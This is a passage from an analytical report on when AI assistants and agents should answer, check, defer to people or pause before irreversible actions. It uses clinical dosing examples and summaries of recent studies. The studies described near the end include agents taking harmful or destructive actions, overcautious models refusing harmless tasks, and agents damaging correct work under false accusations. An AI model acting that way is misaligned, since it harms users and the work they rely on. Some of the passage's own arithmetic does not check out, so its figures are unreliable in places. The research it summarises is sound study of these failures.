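| 0.99 | 0 | 0 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 0.999 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.999 | 0.10 |

A check is most valuable when p is at the threshold. The answer is less likely to pass the check if p is well below the threshold, and the assistant can answer without a check if p is well above it. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026) gives the same rule for consulting an expert, which is worthwhile when the expected reduction in loss exceeds the fee.

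Real checks make mistakes. If a share s of right answers and a share m of wrong ones pass, checking is worth

ps − (1 − p)mλ − k

*Look Before You Leap* (Althoubi, 2026) tested a program that inspects an AI agent's shell commands, its typed instructions to a computer, before they run. The program caught 95.8% of invalid commands and wrongly flagged 10.0% of valid ones. A check on doses with the same error rates would be worth 0.95 × 0.9 − 0.05 × 0.042 × 99 = 0.65, not counting the resources needed to run it. The answers that passed would be right 99.75% of the time, which is enough when λ is 99 but not when it is 999.

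Some parts of Althoubi's program never flagged a valid command, but they caught only half of the errors. With λ at 99, a dose check like that would be worth −1.5, so the clinic should accept the stricter check's false alarms. With λ at 1, the lenient check would be better, at 0.93 against 0.85 for the stricter one. These figures assume that the check catches the assistant's errors at its usual rate. A second look by the same model may not catch them at that rate, because the model can repeat its mistake.

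### Searching, reasoning longer and asking

A search can do more than a check because it can replace a wrong answer with a right one. If the assistant finds the dose in the clinic's table 90% of the time and otherwise abstains, searching gains 0.9 on average and takes a few seconds of computing. But with λ at 99, misreading 1% of the entries it finds would cancel that gain.

Longer reasoning serves more to improve a model's attempt at a question than to check its answer. On UtilityBench, it raised MiMo V2.5's accuracy on answerable questions from 60.5% to 73.7%, but lowered the share of unanswerable questions that it correctly declined from 82.1% to 57.6%. Both measures moved in the same directions for GPT-5.6 Luna. The benchmark's overall score rose for Luna and fell for MiMo, so extra reasoning can't be relied on to make a model safer. A developer could let the model reason for longer and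 still apply a separate check to the result.

Asking the user also has drawbacks. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) gives separate weights to interrupting people, questioning them, doing the wrong thing and intruding on their privacy. In the earlier example of robust and frail patients, finding out which kind of patient a question was about gained 0.8 points on average, so asking is worthwhile if its penalty is less than 0.8 points. Asking gains nothing if the assistant would do the same thing whatever the reply, for example when p is too low to justify answering for either kind of patient.

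### Partial and hedged answers

An assistant that is unsure of a dose can still say which row of the table applies. If that saves two of the five minutes, it is worth 0.4 when right. With a p of 0.999 and the same harm from an error, this partial answer has an expected value of 0.999 × 0.4 − 0.001 × 99 = 0.30, compared with −4 for the full answer in the example. But because a partial answer helps less and a mistake does as much harm, it is worth giving only if p is above 0.996.

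The value of a hedged answer depends on whether people check it. Suppose the assistant writes "200 mg, but please check this", with p at 0.95. Checking a figure takes one minute instead of five, so the reply is worth 0.95 − 0.2 = 0.75 if the clinician checks it and −4.0 if not. The hedged answer is therefore better than silence only if more than 84% of clinicians check.

That condition is hard to meet. In the experiment on capital cities described earlier, participants relied on confidently worded wrong answers 73% of the time, and a hedge would have to bring that rate below 16%, though trained clinicians may be more careful about doses. A link to the right row of the table would probably help more than a warning, because it makes checking quicker. If every answer carries the same warning, clinicians have no reason to check one more carefully than another.

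### Passing the case to a person

The rule p > q − k/(1 + λ) also covers handing a question to a pharmacist. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, call this learning to defer. Their training objective adds the model's loss on the cases it decides to the human's loss on the cases it passes on. If the human does equally well on every case, this reduces to a fixed penalty for each rejection, as in Chow's rule. In their hypothetical example, a model that is poor at detecting melanomas without pigment should still decide those cases if the doctor is even worse at them.

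The table applies this to an assistant with λ at 99, when a pharmacist's time costs 1 per question.

| Question about | Assistant right | Pharmacist right | Answer if p is above | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A common drug | 99.2% | 99.9% | 98.9% | Answer |
| A rare drug | 97% | 95% | 94% | Answer |
| A frail patient | 95% | 99.5% | 98.5% | Pass on |

A fixed threshold of 99% would also send the rare drug to the pharmacist, raising the average loss from 2 points to 5. Looking the drug up would be better than either choice.

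Records usually show only what one person decided about each case, not that person's chance of being right. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) shows how to train a predictor and a deferral rule from such records. The method treats deferring as one more option, with a penalty on each training case that depends on whether the expert got it right. With enough data, it approaches the best combination of predictor and deferral rule. At a λ of 99, however, a clinic needs to know q about as precisely as p, and few pharmacists have thousands of graded answers on file.

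Reviewers' time is also limited. In the endoscopy study *Uncertainty-Aware Prediction Across Endoscopic Domains*, raising a system's accuracy from 68.3% to 85.2% meant sending 75% of cases to experts. Referral caught errors more efficiently in *Real-world evaluation of an OCT-based AI decision-support system*, a study of eye scans. The system referred 21.6% of 412 examinations, and these contained 36 of its 61 errors. But it still got 25 of the other 323 wrong, so ignoring the burden of review, people should review every scan once λ exceeds about 12.

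When cases queue for review, each deferral delays everyone behind it. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard et al., 2026) derives a threshold that accounts for this delay. In this report's notation, the threshold is 1 − M/(1 + λ), where M is the cost of the review plus the expected cost of the added delay. With λ at 99, the threshold is 99% when M is 1 and 90% when a backlog raises M to 10. The paper's system has to answer when the queue is full, so a clinic should keep plain abstention available for when that happens.

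They also point out that the system learns whether an answer was right only if an expert reviews it. If it overestimates its accuracy at some confidence level, it stops deferring those answers, so no review can reveal the mistake. Their algorithm therefore uses a cautious lower estimate of accuracy until it has enough reviews. The algorithm assumes that experts are always right.

### How deferral affects people's decisions

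In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested how withholding a model's predictions affects clinicians' decisions. They asked 259 clinicians to treat patients with acute respiratory failure, which can have several causes at once. On the decisions where the model was likely to mislead, clinicians chose the right treatment 62% of the time without AI and 50% when they saw its wrong predictions. Replacing those predictions with "the model defers to you" restored part of the lost accuracy.

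But clinicians who saw this message left more conditions untreated than they did without AI, and undertreatment may be the more harmful error in these patients. They had all confirmed beforehand that the message didn't mean the patient was healthy. Every clinician did the unaided cases first, so fatigue may explain some of the difference. Still, the result is evidence that people given no answer may not behave as they would without the AI. If λ is 99 and an abstention causes one additional wrong dose per 100 patients, a rises by 1 and the threshold falls to 98%.

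Which cases a model passes to people can also affect how accurately they judge them. Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026), in *Too Much of the Same*, found that deferral methods pass on rare classes disproportionately. On chest X-rays, methods that deferred 10% of all images deferred 38% to 48% of those in the rarer class. They then had 226 people sort 150 deferred images of galaxies into smooth and not smooth. People who saw mostly one class were less accurate on that class than people who saw a balanced set, perhaps because a long run of the same answer made them doubt their judgment. This result may not apply to drug doses, but a clinic should measure its pharmacist's accuracy on the questions the assistant passes to them.

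An expert's accuracy may also change during a shift. Mou and Wynn (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, included the expert's recent results in the deferral rule, which improved decisions when reliability varied over time.

### Passing the question to a less cautious model

Mohamadi and colleagues also use abstention to route questions between models. Their cascade starts with the model they trained at a penalty of 10. If it abstains, the question goes in turn to the models trained at 5, 2, 1 and 0, until one of them answers. On the knights-and-knaves puzzles, the cascade got 88.1% right and 11.5% wrong, with an average of 2.2 queries. Never answering would be better if λ were above about 8.

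The results on MATH show where the errors come from. Scores are points per 100 problems.

| Models in the cascade | Right | Wrong | Score at λ = 1 | Score at λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 62.9% | 2.8% | 60 | 35 |
| 10, 5 | 82.6% | 5.4% | 77 | 29 |
| 10, 5, 2 | 86.7% | 6.2% | 80 | 24 |
| 10, 5, 2, 1 | 88.5% | 6.9% | 82 | 20 |
| 10, 5, 2, 1, 0 | 90.0% | 10.0% | 80 | −10 |

The last model almost always answers. Alone, it gets 88.5% of all the problems right, but in the cascade it sees only the problems that four more cautious models declined. It adds 1.4 right answers and 3.1 wrong ones per 100 problems in the full set, so about two-thirds of its answers are wrong. The cascade ends up with nearly as many errors as that model makes alone (11.4%). With λ at 10, every added model lowers the score. The full cascade is useful when errors do little harm, since it nearly matches a majority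 vote over 16 answers while using 1.58 queries on average. When errors are severe, problems that a model declines should go to a more reliable source rather than a less cautious model.

Asking the same model again has a similar effect. With up to 64 attempts at each puzzle, the model trained at a penalty of 1 went from 77.5% right to 92.5%, but its errors rose from about 3% to 7%. If a model abstains on 99% of its attempts at a question and gives a wrong answer on the rest, a user who keeps pressing "try again" will get a wrong answer within 64 attempts 47% of the time.

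### Pausing before an irreversible action

An AI agent, which carries out tasks with software tools, faces the same decision before each action. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) notes that a user can discard a wrong answer, but the effects of deleting a record or completing a payment last beyond the conversation. Later steps may also build on the mistake. *Revisable by Design* (2026) distinguishes actions that change nothing, those that can be undone exactly, those that someone can compensate for at a cost, and those with no remedy. In effect, λ rises across these groups, so an agent can read files without checking first but should check before making a payment.

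A single check at the right moment can make a task worth attempting. The agent in the earlier example had an 82% chance of completing its 20-step task without an error. With λ at 9, carrying on without a check has an expected value of −0.8. If only the last step is irreversible, a perfect check of the whole task just before that step raises the expected value to 0.6, after subtracting 0.2 for the check itself.

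Agents often don't pause when they should. In *AgentAbstain*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave 17 models 263 pairs of tasks. The two tasks in each pair were identical except for one change that made it wrong to act on one of them. The models acted correctly on 80.6% of the tasks they should have done but abstained correctly on only 59.1% of the others. They were no more careful when an action would change something than when the task was only to report information. Seven models canceled a flight before pointing out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. The models tested are older than the current leading models.

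Caution can also have serious drawbacks in more recent agents. In *SEAM* (Zhou, Xiong and colleagues, 2026), one agent has to book a spa session for a woman who, according to her record, is pregnant and should avoid water above 38 °C. Another page lists the hot tub at 40 °C.

In scenarios like this one, the general-purpose open-weight and Chinese flagship models took the harmful action in 17.5% to 91.6% of runs. Five configurations of Claude and GPT models did so in at most 3.6%, but three of the five completed only 24.2% to 65.5% of the harmless versions.

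A pause can be worthwhile even if it rarely prevents harm. Suppose asking the agent at the final step whether to submit or stop prevents 5 of every 100 harmful confirmations but also blocks 3 of every 100 harmless tasks. With λ at 99, asking would be worthwhile if more than about 0.6% of tasks were harmful.

A prompt can also ask for too much caution. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (2025) tests instructions to quit if the agent can't rule out negative consequences for any action it might take next. Taken literally, they treat λ as infinite, since almost every action carries some risk. The instructions also mention gathering information through safe actions, which is often better than quitting.

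Software can enforce the pause, as it can enforce a threshold. In *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026), users falsely accused agents of mistakes, and the agents often damaged correct work by "fixing" it. A gate that blocked destructive actions until the agent cited evidence or the user confirmed a second time cut this damage by about 72%. Such a gate should cover only actions that are hard to undo, because users who have to approve many harmless actions a day may stop reading the requests.
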